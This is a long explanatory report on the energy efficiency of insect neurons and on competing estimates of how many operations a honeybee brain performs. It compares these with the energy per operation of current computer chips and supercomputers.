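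Spikes in insect neurons probably use little energy, because the cells have so little membrane. Suppose a Kenyon cell has 1,000 square micrometres of membrane, the surface area of a fibre a millimetre long and a third of a micrometre thick. A spike would then use about 4 million ATP molecules, or 0.6 picojoules, which is 30 to 100 times less than sending a spike takes in a rodent. The average bee neuron's entire energy supply would power about 17 such spikes per second, if none went to synapses or to maintaining the resting potential.

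### Energy per bit in the fly's eye

The energy a spike uses doesn't show how much information it carries. In 1998 Simon Laughlin, Rob de Ruyter van Steveninck and John Anderson measured both energy use and information, in bits, in the blowfly *Calliphora vicina*. One bit is the information needed to settle a choice between two equally likely possibilities. They inserted a fine electrode into photoreceptors in the intact eye. According to BioNumbers' *Number of ATP hydrolysed to transmit a bit at a chemical synapse*, they calibrated the light by counting each cell's responses to single photons, and measured its membrane resistance by injecting a randomly varying current.

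They estimated that transmitting one bit at a single chemical synapse uses about 10,000 ATP molecules. The voltage signal in a photoreceptor, or in the large monopolar cell that receives its output, uses between 1 million and 10 million per bit, as does coding with spikes. The synapse, the weakest of these pathways, uses the least energy per bit, which suggests that dividing information among many low-capacity channels saves energy. But Laughlin (2004) noted in *Relationships Between Energy Consumption and Information Capacity Illustrated by fly Photoreceptors* that extra cells also take a fixed amount of energy to build and maintain.

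Niven and colleagues later compared the same type of photoreceptor in four species: the blowfly, the flesh fly *Sarcophaga carnaria*, and two fruit flies, *Drosophila virilis* and *D. melanogaster*. They showed each cell the same flickering light 50 times. Averaging the responses gave the signal, and whatever differed from the average was noise. They then calculated the information rate with Claude Shannon's formula:

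information rate = ∫ log₂(1 + S(f)/N(f)) df

Here S(f) and N(f) are the signal and noise power at frequency f. A cell can carry more information by responding to a wider range of frequencies or by having a higher signal-to-noise ratio at each frequency.

The cell's energy use was calculated from measurements of its voltage and resistance, using an electrical model with two leaks, one through the channels that light opens and one through potassium channels. In a steady state, the leaks and the pump must balance, which fixes the size of each current. The pump moves one net charge out of the cell per ATP, so its current gives the rate of ATP use. For a blowfly cell in bright light, this came to 7 × 10⁹ ATP per second. Measurements of the retina's oxygen consumption had given 6.5 × 10⁹, so the electrical method seems to account for nearly all of the energy used.

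In dim light the four species performed almost identically, because the random arrival of photons limited them all. In light close to full daylight they differed greatly:

| Species | Information rate in bright light, bits per second |
|---|---|
| *Drosophila melanogaster* | 197 |
| *Drosophila virilis* | 512 |
| Blowfly | 955 |
| Flesh fly | 1,130 |

Across the four species, a fivefold rise in information rate came with a 25-fold rise in energy use. The high-capacity cells therefore use about five times as much energy per bit when every cell works at its own maximum rate. When the cells transmit at the same rate, the high-capacity cells use about ten times as much energy per bit, because their fixed energy use is much higher. In darkness, a blowfly or flesh fly photoreceptor uses about 2 billion ATP molecules per second, 20 times as many as a *D. melanogaster* photoreceptor. Niven and colleagues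 estimated that total energy use rises with the 1.7 power of the maximum information rate and energy use in darkness with the 1.5 power, though four species are too few to determine either exponent precisely.

The logarithm in Shannon's formula explains much of this. When the signal is already much stronger than the noise, doubling the signal-to-noise ratio adds only one bit per second for each hertz of bandwidth. Reducing noise requires more microvilli, the tiny light-sensitive folds in a photoreceptor's membrane, each with its own channels, and energy use rises in proportion to the number of open channels. Faster responses also take more energy. A membrane's voltage changes faster when its resistance is lower, but lower resistance lets more ions leak through, and the pump uses energy to move them back.

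Fast, precise photoreceptors use less energy per bit in bright light because their fixed energy use is spread over more information. From the dimmest to the brightest light, the energy used per bit fell about tenfold in the two large flies and threefold in *D. melanogaster*. This gain depends on using the photoreceptors' capacity, and an insect that doesn't need that capacity still spends energy maintaining it.

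Spiking neurons show a similar pattern. *The Natural Variation of a Neural Code* compared H1, a motion-sensitive neuron, in blowflies and flesh flies. The blowflies' neurons carried 20% more information but fired 45% more often, so each spike carried about 17% less information.

If spare capacity uses this much energy, natural selection should remove it, and some evidence suggests that it does. Niven and Laughlin report that laboratory fruit flies, which don't need sight to find food or mates, have smaller eyes the longer their line has been in captivity. In harvester-ant queens, visual regions of the brain shrink after the mating flight, when the queen moves underground. Because idle photoreceptors use so much energy, selection could also favor the loss of eyes in cave animals, which Darwin attributed to disuse alone.

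### How neurons save energy

Short nerve fibres use less energy because they have less membrane to charge during a spike and less for ions to leak through at rest. Halving both the length and the diameter of a fibre cuts its surface to a quarter. A bee's fibres can be short because its brain is so small and because neurons that communicate heavily can sit close together. Thinner fibres conduct more slowly, though, and their spikes are less reliable because the random opening of a few ion channels has a larger effect. Some fibres can't be shortened because they have to reach a particular sense organ or muscle.

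Over such short distances, many insect neurons don't need spikes and instead use graded signals, in which the voltage varies continuously with the input. In *Consequences of Converting Graded to Action Potentials upon Neural Information Coding*, Sengupta, Laughlin and Niven (2014) simulated a patch of membrane with and without the sodium channels that produce spikes. The graded version carried up to 2,240 bits per second, while the spiking version carried up to 235 and used almost ten times as much energy per second. Some of the information was lost during the spikes, because a neuron can't register its inputs while it is firing.

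The 1998 blowfly work did not find this advantage, as graded signals used at least as much energy per bit as spikes. The later simulation modelled a single small patch, and in most runs the only noise came from the random opening of the patch's own channels. Those conditions favour graded signals, which fade with distance and pick up noise at every synapse, whereas a spike regains its full height as it travels. In both studies, a graded neuron can carry far more information per second than a spiking one, so a brain needs fewer of them and has fewer resting potentials to maintain.

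Sparse firing means that only a few neurons in a population are active at a time. For example, a given odour activates only a small fraction of Kenyon cells. The most energy-efficient fraction depends on how much energy neurons use when firing compared with resting. Suppose 100 neurons each use 1 unit of energy at rest and 10 more when active. With 50 active, they can form about 10²⁹ different patterns, or 96 bits, for 600 units, which is 6.2 units per bit. With 15 active, they can represent 58 bits for 250 units, or 4.3 per bit. If firing takes 100 extra units instead of 10, the number of active neurons that minimises energy per bit falls to four or five.

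A sparse code needs more neurons to represent the same amount of information, because 15 active neurons out of 100 carry fewer bits than 50 active ones would. The bee's mushroom bodies contain about a third of the neurons in its brain, and each of these neurons uses energy to maintain its resting potential, even though most are silent at any given time.

Brains also save energy by storing memory at the synapse. *Of Brains and Computers* (Rabaey, 2022) lists storing information where the brain processes it among its design principles for efficient computing. When a bee learns that an odour predicts sugar, synapses in its brain become stronger or weaker, which makes the next signal that crosses them larger or smaller. The brain doesn't have to fetch a stored number, whereas a conventional chip spends much of its energy moving data. But a synapse's strength is available only at that synapse,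 so a bee can't copy what it has learned to another part of its brain or to another bee, as a computer can copy a file. Each connection also needs its own physical machinery, even when it is idle.

Finally, neurons use slow and noisy components. Song, Postma and colleagues (2012), in *Stochastic, Adaptive Sampling of Information by Microvilli in Fly Photoreceptors*, describe a fly photoreceptor as a collection of tens of thousands of microvilli, each of which responds at random to single photons. One microvillus is a poor detector, but the cell adds up their responses. Halving a random error by averaging takes four times as many components, so this approach saves energy only where rough answers are good enough. Slowness also saves energy. The photoreceptors of crane flies, which fly slowly, have few open potassium channels, so they leak less but can't follow rapid changes.

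The right choice of channels can also save energy without reducing performance. In the photoreceptors of *D. melanogaster*, Shaker potassium channels are partly open at rest and close in bright light. Mutants without these channels develop a permanent leak instead. Their photoreceptors transmit less information, and *Information and Efficiency in the Nervous System* reports that they use almost twice as much energy.

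### The Landauer limit

However economical a neuron is, physics sets a minimum on one part of what it does. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature:

kT ln 2 = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ J/K × 300 K × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ J

Making a single ATP takes about 50 times the thermodynamic minimum energy for one bit. The blowfly synapse uses 10,000 ATP per bit, or 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ J, about 500,000 times the minimum. A blowfly photoreceptor in bright light uses about 7 million ATP per bit, or 10⁻¹² J, nearly 400 million times the minimum. Neurons use so much more than the minimum because they need many ions to produce a fast signal that stands out from the noise.

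Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, while the blowfly figures are for transmitting it, so the comparison needs some care. In principle, a system that works slowly enough can send a bit, or perform a computation that it could run backwards, with less heat than kT ln 2. The limit also doesn't account for speed or the number of operations a task requires. It is the same for a bee and a chip at the same temperature, so it can't explain why one would be more efficient than the other.

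Under Landauer's limit, a brain using ten microwatts can erase at most about 3.5 × 10¹⁵ bits per second. Sejnowski and Churchland's figure of ten teraflops is within this limit as long as each operation erases no more than about 350 bits.

The ATP budget is a stricter test of the ten trillion operations per second figure. At 7 × 10¹³ ATP per second, each operation would get seven ATP, enough to pump out 21 sodium ions. Some chemical steps inside a neuron use that little energy, so the figure could be right if it counts them. Passing information between neurons takes more. If a bee's synapses use as much ATP per bit as the blowfly's, the brain's entire energy supply would cover about 7 billion bits per second, less than a thousandth of ten trillion.

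## How many operations an insect brain performs

A bee's energy budget limits how many signals its brain can send, but this limit can't be read as a speed in FLOP/s because neurons don't do floating-point arithmetic. Researchers instead count the arithmetic operations that a computer model of the brain needs, and the count depends on how much of the biology the model includes.

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, compares expressing a brain's computing power in FLOP/s to asking how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge. The answer depends on what the bricks have to do, such as carry the same traffic or reproduce the steel bridge beam by beam. Carlsmith, a philosopher, wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, and consulted more than 30 experts. He looked for a number of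 FLOP/s that would be enough to do what the human brain does, given the right software and plenty of fast memory, though a smaller number might also be enough.

Mental arithmetic shows how large the difference can be. A computer adds two six-digit numbers in one FLOP. A person takes a couple of seconds, which is about two quadrillion FLOP at Carlsmith's rough figure of a quadrillion (10¹⁵) FLOP/s for the human brain.

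### Synaptic events and firing decisions

Carlsmith's main approach, which he calls the mechanistic method, adds up the arithmetic needed to model the brain's signalling:

FLOP/s = (synapses × events per synapse per second × FLOP per event) + (neurons × FLOP/s per neuron)

The first part covers synaptic events, meaning the arrival of one signal at one synapse. In the simplest model, each event takes a single addition, which raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that represents the synapse's strength. The second part covers firing decisions, which involve tracking each neuron's voltage and determining when the neuron spikes.

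In 2021 Eleni Shor, then an intern at Open Philanthropy, applied this formula to the honeybee. She took the figures of a million neurons and a billion synapses from a 2001 review by the researchers Randolf Menzel and Martin Giurfa, and used Carlsmith's values for human neurons for all the other inputs. She calculated the central estimate below. The figures in the other two columns were calculated with every input at the bottom or the top of its range.

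| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events per synapse per second | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| FLOP per event | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| FLOP/s for 10⁹ synapses | 10⁸ | 3 × 10⁹ | 10¹¹ |
| FLOP/s per neuron | 10² | 10⁴ | 10⁶ |
| FLOP/s for 10⁶ neurons | 10⁸ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹² |
| Total FLOP/s | 2 × 10⁸ | 1.3 × 10¹⁰ | 1.1 × 10¹² |

Firing decisions make up about three-quarters of the bee's central total. At the central values, they take 10,000 FLOP/s per neuron, while a bee neuron's roughly 1,000 synapses take only 3,000. The bee's total therefore depends mostly on the computation needed to model a neuron's firing decisions, which is also the least certain input. In a human brain, synapses would take more computation than firing decisions if the brain has roughly 10¹⁵ of them, as the computer scientist Ralph Merkle estimated in 1989. Each neuron would then have about 12,000 synapses, which would take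 35,000 FLOP/s, compared with the same 10,000 for firing decisions.

### The cost of a model neuron

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) lists how many floating-point operations (FLOP) common neuron models need per millisecond of simulated time. The leaky integrate-and-fire model, which sums a neuron's inputs, lets the charge leak away and fires at a threshold, needs 4 to 40 FLOP. The Izhikevich model adds a second variable for the neuron's recovery, so it can also produce bursts of spikes. It needs 10 to 40 FLOP in a coarse simulation and hundreds or thousands in a precise one. The Hodgkin-Huxley model calculates the sodium and potassium currents behind each spike and needs from a few hundred to well over a thousand FLOP.

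At these rates, simulating a million neurons takes between 4 billion and 40 billion FLOP/s with the leaky integrate-and-fire model and roughly a trillion with Hodgkin-Huxley. Shor's central value of 10,000 FLOP/s per neuron matches the simplest of the three models, and her highest value matches the most detailed. Her lowest value is one operation per neuron every 10 milliseconds, which is too few for any of the three. A program could run that few only by skipping neurons that are receiving no input.

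The number of operations also depends on the model's time step, because halving it doubles the number of updates. Ye (2026), in *FPGAFly*, updated all 166,700 neurons of a model fly every 0.1 milliseconds. That is 1.7 billion updates a second, each with about seven additions and multiplications, or about 12 billion operations a second. A simple model of a fly can thus need as much arithmetic as Shor's central estimate for a bee, even though a bee has six times as many neurons.

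*The case for emulating insect brains* (Collins 2018) gives two very different figures for the honeybee. The first, 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, multiplies a million neurons by 1,000 synapses each and 10 spikes per second, and counts one operation each time a spike reaches a synapse. This is close to Shor's central estimate, but partly by coincidence. Collins assumed a spike rate 30 times higher than Shor did, counted a tenth as many operations per spike at each synapse, and left out the operations for deciding whether a neuron fires.

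The second figure is 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Collins considers simple neuron models "almost certainly" too unrealistic, so he multiplied the first figure by 1.2 million, the FLOP/s needed to simulate one detailed Hodgkin-Huxley neuron. But the first figure counts synaptic events, and 1.2 million FLOP/s is enough to simulate a whole neuron regardless of how many events it receives. Each neuron in his calculation receives 10,000 events a second, so he counted its computation 10,000 times. Multiplying 1.2 million FLOP/s by the number of neurons instead gives 1.2 × 10¹² FLOP/s, almost the same as Shor's upper figure.

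Landauer's limit allows a ten-microwatt brain to erase at most 3.5 × 10¹⁵ bits per second. If each operation erases at least one bit, the brain itself can't perform 1.2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. A simulation could still need that much arithmetic, because a computer may do far more work than the system it simulates.

### How much detail is enough

Neurons receive most of their inputs on branches called dendrites, and inputs on the same branch can affect one another before they reach the rest of the cell. A model can represent this by dividing the neuron into compartments, each with its own voltage. Zanichelli and colleagues note that two to five compartments are probably enough in many situations, though very detailed models use hundreds. At 1.2 million FLOP/s per compartment, a bee's brain would need 6 × 10¹² FLOP/s with five compartments per neuron and more than 10¹⁴ with hundreds.

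An even higher estimate comes from a study cited in a comment on Shor's post. Researchers trained artificial neural networks to predict the output of a detailed model of a pyramidal neuron, a large cell from the mammalian cortex. A good match required five to eight layers with up to 256 artificial neurons each. Running one such network once per millisecond would take at least half a billion FLOP/s, so running a million would take about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

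An estimate based on a pyramidal neuron is a poor guide to a bee brain. Much of the pyramidal neuron's complexity came from NMDA receptors, which make its dendrites respond disproportionately to clusters of inputs. A neuron in the mammalian cortex uses about 70 times as much power as the average bee neuron and has far more membrane on which inputs can interact. A network that predicts a neuron's output may also need more arithmetic than a direct simulation of the neuron. Collins himself cites work by Ujfalussy and colleagues, who replaced a detailed neuron with a few linked mathematical functions and got very similar activity.

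Some of the other studies he cites suggest that simple neurons can do a lot. MaBouDi and colleagues modelled part of the honeybee's smell pathway with leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, and the model learned to distinguish odours in a way consistent with bees' behaviour. Tschopp and colleagues wired simple units together like part of a fly's visual system and trained the network to track objects. Some units learned to respond to particular orientations and directions of motion without being programmed to. However, each model reproduces only one ability, while a bee needs the same neurons to support many.

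Carlsmith found that experts often disagree about where the burden of proof lies. Some start with simple models that have had some success and want evidence before adding detail, while others start with everything known about a neuron and want evidence before leaving anything out. The second group's best example is the roundworm *C. elegans*. It has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of its connections since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, no simulated worm behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations.

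A shortage of computing power can't explain this. At 1.2 million FLOP/s each, 302 detailed neurons need less than half a billion FLOP/s, which an ordinary laptop can easily provide. The models lacked information, such as the strength of each connection and how each cell responds to its inputs. A wiring diagram is therefore not enough to build a working model of the worm, but this doesn't mean that such a model would need a great deal of arithmetic.

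### Where ten teraflops could come from

The mechanistic formula counts a synapse only when a signal arrives. Many simulations instead update every synapse at every time step, typically every 0.1 milliseconds, whether or not a signal has arrived. At one operation per update, that is 10,000 operations per synapse per second, or 10¹³ FLOP/s (ten teraflops) for a billion synapses. Sejnowski and Churchland gave the same figure for the bee in 1993.

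They showed no calculation, so this is only one possible reconstruction. Ten teraflops is also 10 million FLOP/s per neuron, enough for a Hodgkin-Huxley model with about eight compartments. A third possibility is 100 events per second at each synapse, with 100 FLOP per event, but this rate is 100 times the top of Carlsmith's range. If each event carried one bit, and each bit took 10,000 ATP molecules as in the blowfly, the events would use 14 times the bee brain's entire energy supply.

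The first two reconstructions make the figure a reasonable estimate of what a simulation would need, but not a count of the operations the brain performs, because most of the simulation's updates would be to inactive synapses.

More recent estimates based on the same kind of simulation are similar. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website for the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, gives 5 to 10 petaflops (5 × 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s) for a mouse brain. At the website's density of 500 million synapses per cubic millimetre, the mouse has a little over 200 billion synapses, so simulating each synapse takes 20,000 to 50,000 FLOP/s. Applying this rate to a bee gives 2 to 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. Scaling by the number of neurons instead gives a higher figure, about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, because a mouse neuron has about three times as many synapses as a bee neuron.

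An event-driven simulation, which calculates only when a spike or synaptic event occurs, needs less arithmetic. Zanichelli and colleagues expect it to reduce the total by a few orders of magnitude, because most of the calculations are for synapses. A hundredfold reduction would bring the estimate for the bee to between 2 and 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, well within the range calculated from Carlsmith's inputs. Most of the gap between the 1993 figure and Shor's therefore comes from how a program schedules its calculations.

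### Scaling from the retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec avoided modelling neurons altogether. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, started with the human retina, because robot vision programs already did a similar job. Each of the million fibres in the optic nerve reports an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, about ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions to detect an edge or movement, so matching the retina would take:

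10⁶ detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10⁹ instructions per second

Moravec took the human brain to be 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gave it 10¹⁴ instructions per second. He divided this by 100 billion neurons to get 1,000 instructions per second per neuron. He put insects at about 100,000 neurons, so an insect would need 100 million instructions per second. A honeybee, with a million neurons, would need a billion.

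The result depends on whether the method scales by volume or by number of neurons. The retina has 100 million neurons, so Moravec's figure for it works out to 10 instructions per second per neuron. His figure for the whole brain is a hundred times higher per neuron because he scaled by volume, and the brain has 100,000 times the retina's volume but only 1,000 times its neurons. At the retina's rate per neuron, a honeybee would need just 10 million instructions per second.

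Moravec acknowledged that 1,000 instructions per second are probably too few to simulate a neuron. His figure assumes an efficient program that reproduces what a group of about a thousand neurons does together. This approach may work less well for insects. He also described their neurons as hardwired from birth, each with its own connections and function, which would give a program fewer shortcuts. Carlsmith gives such estimates less weight than the mechanistic method, partly because the retina may not be typical of the rest of the brain.

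He also briefly describes a method based on communication. The research group AI Impacts found that several computers it compared could pass about 1.7 billion signals per second between the points of a network for every 10¹² FLOP/s of speed. A bee's billion synapses, at 0.1 to 1 event per second each, pass 100 million to a billion signals per second. A typical computer that could handle this traffic would run at 6 × 10¹⁰ to 6 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s. This figure depends on how engineers balance arithmetic and communication in their machines, so it is weak evidence of how much arithmetic a bee's brain would need.

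### Signals the formula leaves out

Many insect neurons send graded signals instead of spikes, so their synapses have no separate events to count, and a simulation has to update them continuously. If a tenth of the bee's synapses were graded and a program updated each one every millisecond, using one FLOP per update, this would add 10¹¹ FLOP/s, about eight times Shor's central total. The true fraction could be higher or lower, but graded synapses are probably the most important omission for an insect, and event-driven simulation does little to reduce the computation they require.

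Gap junctions, which let current flow directly between two neurons, also work continuously. With ten per neuron, a bee's brain would have 5 million of them. Each would take about four operations per step to find the voltage difference, convert it to a current and apply that current to both cells. At one step per millisecond, this adds 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. The number per neuron is a guess, because brain maps tend to miss gap junctions. The junctions are about 2 nanometres across, and the images used for mapping usually have a resolution of 10 to 20 nanometres.

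Neuromodulators are chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons behave. They usually act slowly, so they need few updates. Ten of them per neuron, each updated ten times a second at 10 FLOP, would add only 10⁹ FLOP/s, which barely changes the total. They do make a model harder to build, because biologists would have to find out where each chemical acts and what it does there.

Learning could add many more operations because it changes the synapses. A common rule strengthens a synapse if the sending neuron fires within tens of milliseconds before the receiving one, and weakens it if the order is reversed. Updating every synapse every 10 milliseconds at 10 FLOP per update would take 1,000 FLOP per synapse per second, or 10¹² FLOP per second for the whole brain. Shor's central values allow only three FLOP per synapse per second. If the rule is simple, a program can avoid most of this work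 by waiting until the next spike and then calculating everything that has changed since the last one. Zanichelli and colleagues left long-term learning out of the models behind their estimates, so a bee simulated with those models could not form new memories, such as which flowers offer food.

Carlsmith lists other possible signals, including the electric fields around neurons and the activity of glial cells, which surround and support neurons. If an accurate model had to follow individual molecules, no plausible computer could run it. A 2008 roadmap for human brain emulation, which Zanichelli and colleagues cite, gave a range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s, depending on the level of detail. Scaling that range down by the number of neurons gives about 10¹⁰ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s for a bee.

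### Human values in an insect brain

Shor was unsure whether values for human neurons apply to bees, and noted evidence that smaller animals perceive faster changes, which could mean that their synapses are active more often. The brain's energy supply limits how far the rate can rise. If each event carries one bit and each bit takes as much ATP as in the blowfly, a billion events per second, or one per synapse, would use about 14% of the bee brain's ATP. Ten events per synapse per second, the rate Collins assumed, would use 140%. An average of one to three events per synapse per second seems possible, and at three, Shor's central total rises to 4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s.

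The number of synapses matters less. A fruit fly has about 50 million synapses and 140,000 neurons, or roughly 360 synapses per neuron. If bees have the same ratio, they have 360 million synapses instead of a billion, which lowers the central total by only about 15%.

Insect neurons may need to be modelled with more compartments than their small size suggests. In a typical human neuron, signals travel from the dendrites through the cell body to the axon. In many insect neurons, the cell body sits on a side branch and the same fibres both receive and send signals. Different parts of one cell can therefore do partly separate jobs, which a model that treats each neuron as a single point could miss.

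### The spread of estimates

| Estimate for the honeybee | Main assumption | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec's method, scaled by retinal neurons | A program imitates the function of groups of neurons | 10⁷ |
| Shor's formula, lowest inputs | Little arithmetic per neuron and few synaptic events | 2 × 10⁸ |
| Moravec's method, scaled by brain neurons | 1,000 instructions per second per neuron | 10⁹ |
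| Collins, simple neurons | 10 events per synapse per second, one FLOP each | 10¹⁰ |
| Shor, central | Human values, simple neurons | 1.3 × 10¹⁰ |
| AI Impacts' ratio | Computers' usual balance of signals and arithmetic | 6 × 10¹⁰ to 6 × 10¹¹ |
| Shor's formula, highest inputs | Detailed neurons, 100 FLOP per event | 1.1 × 10¹² |
| Collins, detailed neurons, corrected | One Hodgkin-Huxley model per neuron | 1.2 × 10¹² |
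| Sejnowski and Churchland, 1993 | Not stated | 10¹³ |
| Zanichelli and colleagues, scaled from the mouse | Every synapse updated at every step | 2 × 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |
| Deep network for each neuron | Bee neurons as complex as pyramidal neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| Collins, detailed neurons, as published | Cost of a neuron charged to every synaptic event | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ |

The estimates span nine orders of magnitude, mostly because they were made to answer different questions. For an efficient emulation with simple neurons, about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s is the best single figure, and graded signals could plausibly raise it to 10¹¹. More detailed neuron models would raise it to 10¹² or 10¹³. Nobody yet knows how much detail an emulation of a bee's brain requires. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, a summary of the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, suggests that emulations of bee-sized brains could arrive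 within the decade, and lists questions that such a project would have to answer, including which structures are essential.

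## What an operation costs in silicon, and the size of the gap

Estimates of the bee brain's speed range from 10⁷ to 10¹⁶ operations per second, so at a power of ten microwatts its operations per joule are uncertain by the same nine orders of magnitude. A computer's operations per joule also vary widely, because most of a processor's energy goes to things other than arithmetic.

### Where a processor's energy goes

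A digital chip represents each bit as a high or low voltage on a wire. Transistors act as switches that connect the wire to the power supply, which charges it, or to ground, which drains the charge and turns its energy into heat. One cycle of charging and draining uses:

energy = capacitance × voltage²

Capacitance is the charge that the wire and its transistors hold per volt. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, list typical energies for chips made with CMOS, the standard technology for digital processors:

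| Event | Energy, picojoules |
|---|---|
| Switching one logic gate | 0.0001–0.1 |
| One 16-bit floating-point operation | 0.15 |
| Sending one bit across the chip | 0.6 |
| Sending one bit off the chip | 1–10 |
| Reading one bit from DRAM | 5 |

DRAM is a computer's main memory, which sits on separate chips from the processor. Reading a 16-bit number from it takes about 80 picojoules, more than 500 times the energy of an operation on that number.

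A modern chip contains kilometres of wire, which accounts for a growing share of the chip's energy use. A smaller transistor takes less energy to switch, but a wire's capacitance depends mainly on its length, and the capacitance per centimetre has stayed at about 2 picofarads since at least 2007.

Transistors also leak current when they are not switching. By the figures Ho and colleagues cite, a chip with 80 billion transistors, as many as Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chip, would lose about 520 watts to leakage if they were the older, flat kind. It would lose about a hundredth of a watt if they were FinFETs, in which the current runs through a raised fin. With FinFETs, leakage is therefore a small part of the total power in theory, but a chip waiting for data still draws a lot because its clock, memory and control circuits keep running.

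Control circuits use energy even when the chip is busy. *Architectures for the AI Era* (Jouppi, 2025) reports that control logic and short-term storage use most of the energy when an ordinary processor multiplies matrices. An 8-bit addition takes only 0.03 picojoules, even on a 45-nanometre chip from the late 2000s. (Nanometre figures name manufacturing generations, and smaller means newer.) Jouppi works on Google's TPU, an AI chip that passes numbers between neighbouring units in a 256 × 256 grid. The grid uses each number more than 100 times per fetch and reduces the overhead per operation more than tenfold, but it does little besides matrix multiplication.

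Modern chips still use many transistors per operation, an inefficiency Mead criticised in 1990. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it can do per clock cycle, while Ho and colleagues estimate that a 16-bit multiplier needs about 4,800. Even if only a third of the H100's transistors serve 16-bit arithmetic, that is still about ten times as many per operation as a multiplier needs.

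Efficiency ratings usually leave out the power used for cooling. In a modern data centre, cooling and power delivery normally draw less power than the computers do, so including them would change the gap by less than a factor of two.

### Moving data outweighs arithmetic

*Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) gives the energy of a 32-bit operation on a 7-nanometre chip as 1.31 picojoules, and that of a 64-bit read from ordinary DRAM as about 1,300 picojoules. High-bandwidth memory, which stacks DRAM close to the processor, reduces the read to 250 to 450 picojoules. A 64-bit read delivers two 32-bit numbers, so reading one number from ordinary DRAM takes about 500 times as much energy as the operation, and reading it from high-bandwidth memory takes about 100 to 170 times as much.

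A program can spread this energy over many operations by reusing each number it fetches. *How to keep pushing ML accelerator performance?* (2025) treats the energy of a task as a sum of two parts:

energy per task = operations × energy per operation + bytes moved × energy per byte

The second part has a separate term for each level of memory because reading on-chip memory takes much less energy than reading DRAM. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts the difference at about a hundredfold per byte. On an older, 65-nanometre chip, according to *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025), one DRAM access uses the energy of about 200 multiply-accumulates, and one on-chip memory access uses the energy of six. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, so it counts as two operations.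 On that chip, arithmetic would use more energy than DRAM only if the program used each fetched number in more than 200 multiply-accumulates.

A simulated brain offers few chances for reuse. Each synapse has its own strength, and a spike that crosses it uses that number once.

The most detailed recent measurement is in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026), which ran Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on Nvidia's B300 AI chip and measured the energy used per token (a word or part of a word). When about 16,000 tokens precede it, each new token takes 3.6 billion multiply-accumulates. To find the energy of the arithmetic alone, the paper simulated every gate of an 8-bit floating-point circuit laid out in 5-nanometre technology. One multiply-accumulate used 0.246 picojoules in the simulation, so the arithmetic for one token would use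 0.89 millijoules.

The B300 used 994 millijoules per token when it served one user, 1,120 times the energy needed for the arithmetic. With sixteen users it used 347 millijoules per token, 391 times the energy needed for the arithmetic, and each user waited three times as long. Sharing saves energy because the chip fetches the model's weights, the numbers that set the strengths of its connections, once for all sixteen users. The one-user figure is the closer comparison with a bee's brain, which serves only one bee.

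For a single user, the B300 reads about 3.9 gigabytes from memory per token. At 5 picojoules per bit, this takes about 160 millijoules, or 175 times the energy of the arithmetic. Manohararajah and Thangarasa attribute most of the remaining energy to a fixed delay of more than a millisecond per token. The board draws 461 watts during this delay, while software and control circuits step the chip through a long series of small operations. They inferred this from the timing and did not profile the software. They are also designing a competing chip, which gives them a reason to stress the B300's waste. They estimate that hand-tuned software would cut the ratios by about half. The chip would still use several hundred times the energy of its arithmetic.

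Designs that reduce other overheads still use much of their energy on memory. *Sangam* (2025) simulated a language-model accelerator that computes next to its DRAM, and data access still took roughly 80–95% of the energy. *Hardware Acceleration of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) simulated a chip for models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. The chip would use 3.9 watts while producing 50 outputs a second, and DRAM reads would account for 51% of that power.

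### Operations per joule in current machines

KAIROS, a 46-kilowatt machine at the University of Toulouse, ranked first in the June 2026 Green500, a list of supercomputers ranked by energy efficiency (TOP500, 2026). It achieved 73.28 gigaflops per watt, or 7.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per joule, while solving a large set of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. The top ten had not changed by November, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026).

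Measured efficiency depends heavily on the test. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) ranks El Capitan, an American supercomputer, on three tests. On the same test as KAIROS, it reaches 1.809 exaflops (1.809 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s) on 29.7 megawatts, or 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per joule. On a test that allows lower-precision arithmetic for most of the work, it reaches 16.7 exaflops. The third test uses equations in which most coefficients are zero, so the machine fetches many numbers but performs few operations on each, and its speed falls to 17.41 petaflops (1.741 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s). If the machine draws the same power in all three, its efficiency ranges from 6 × 10⁸ to 6 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule, a factor of almost a thousand.

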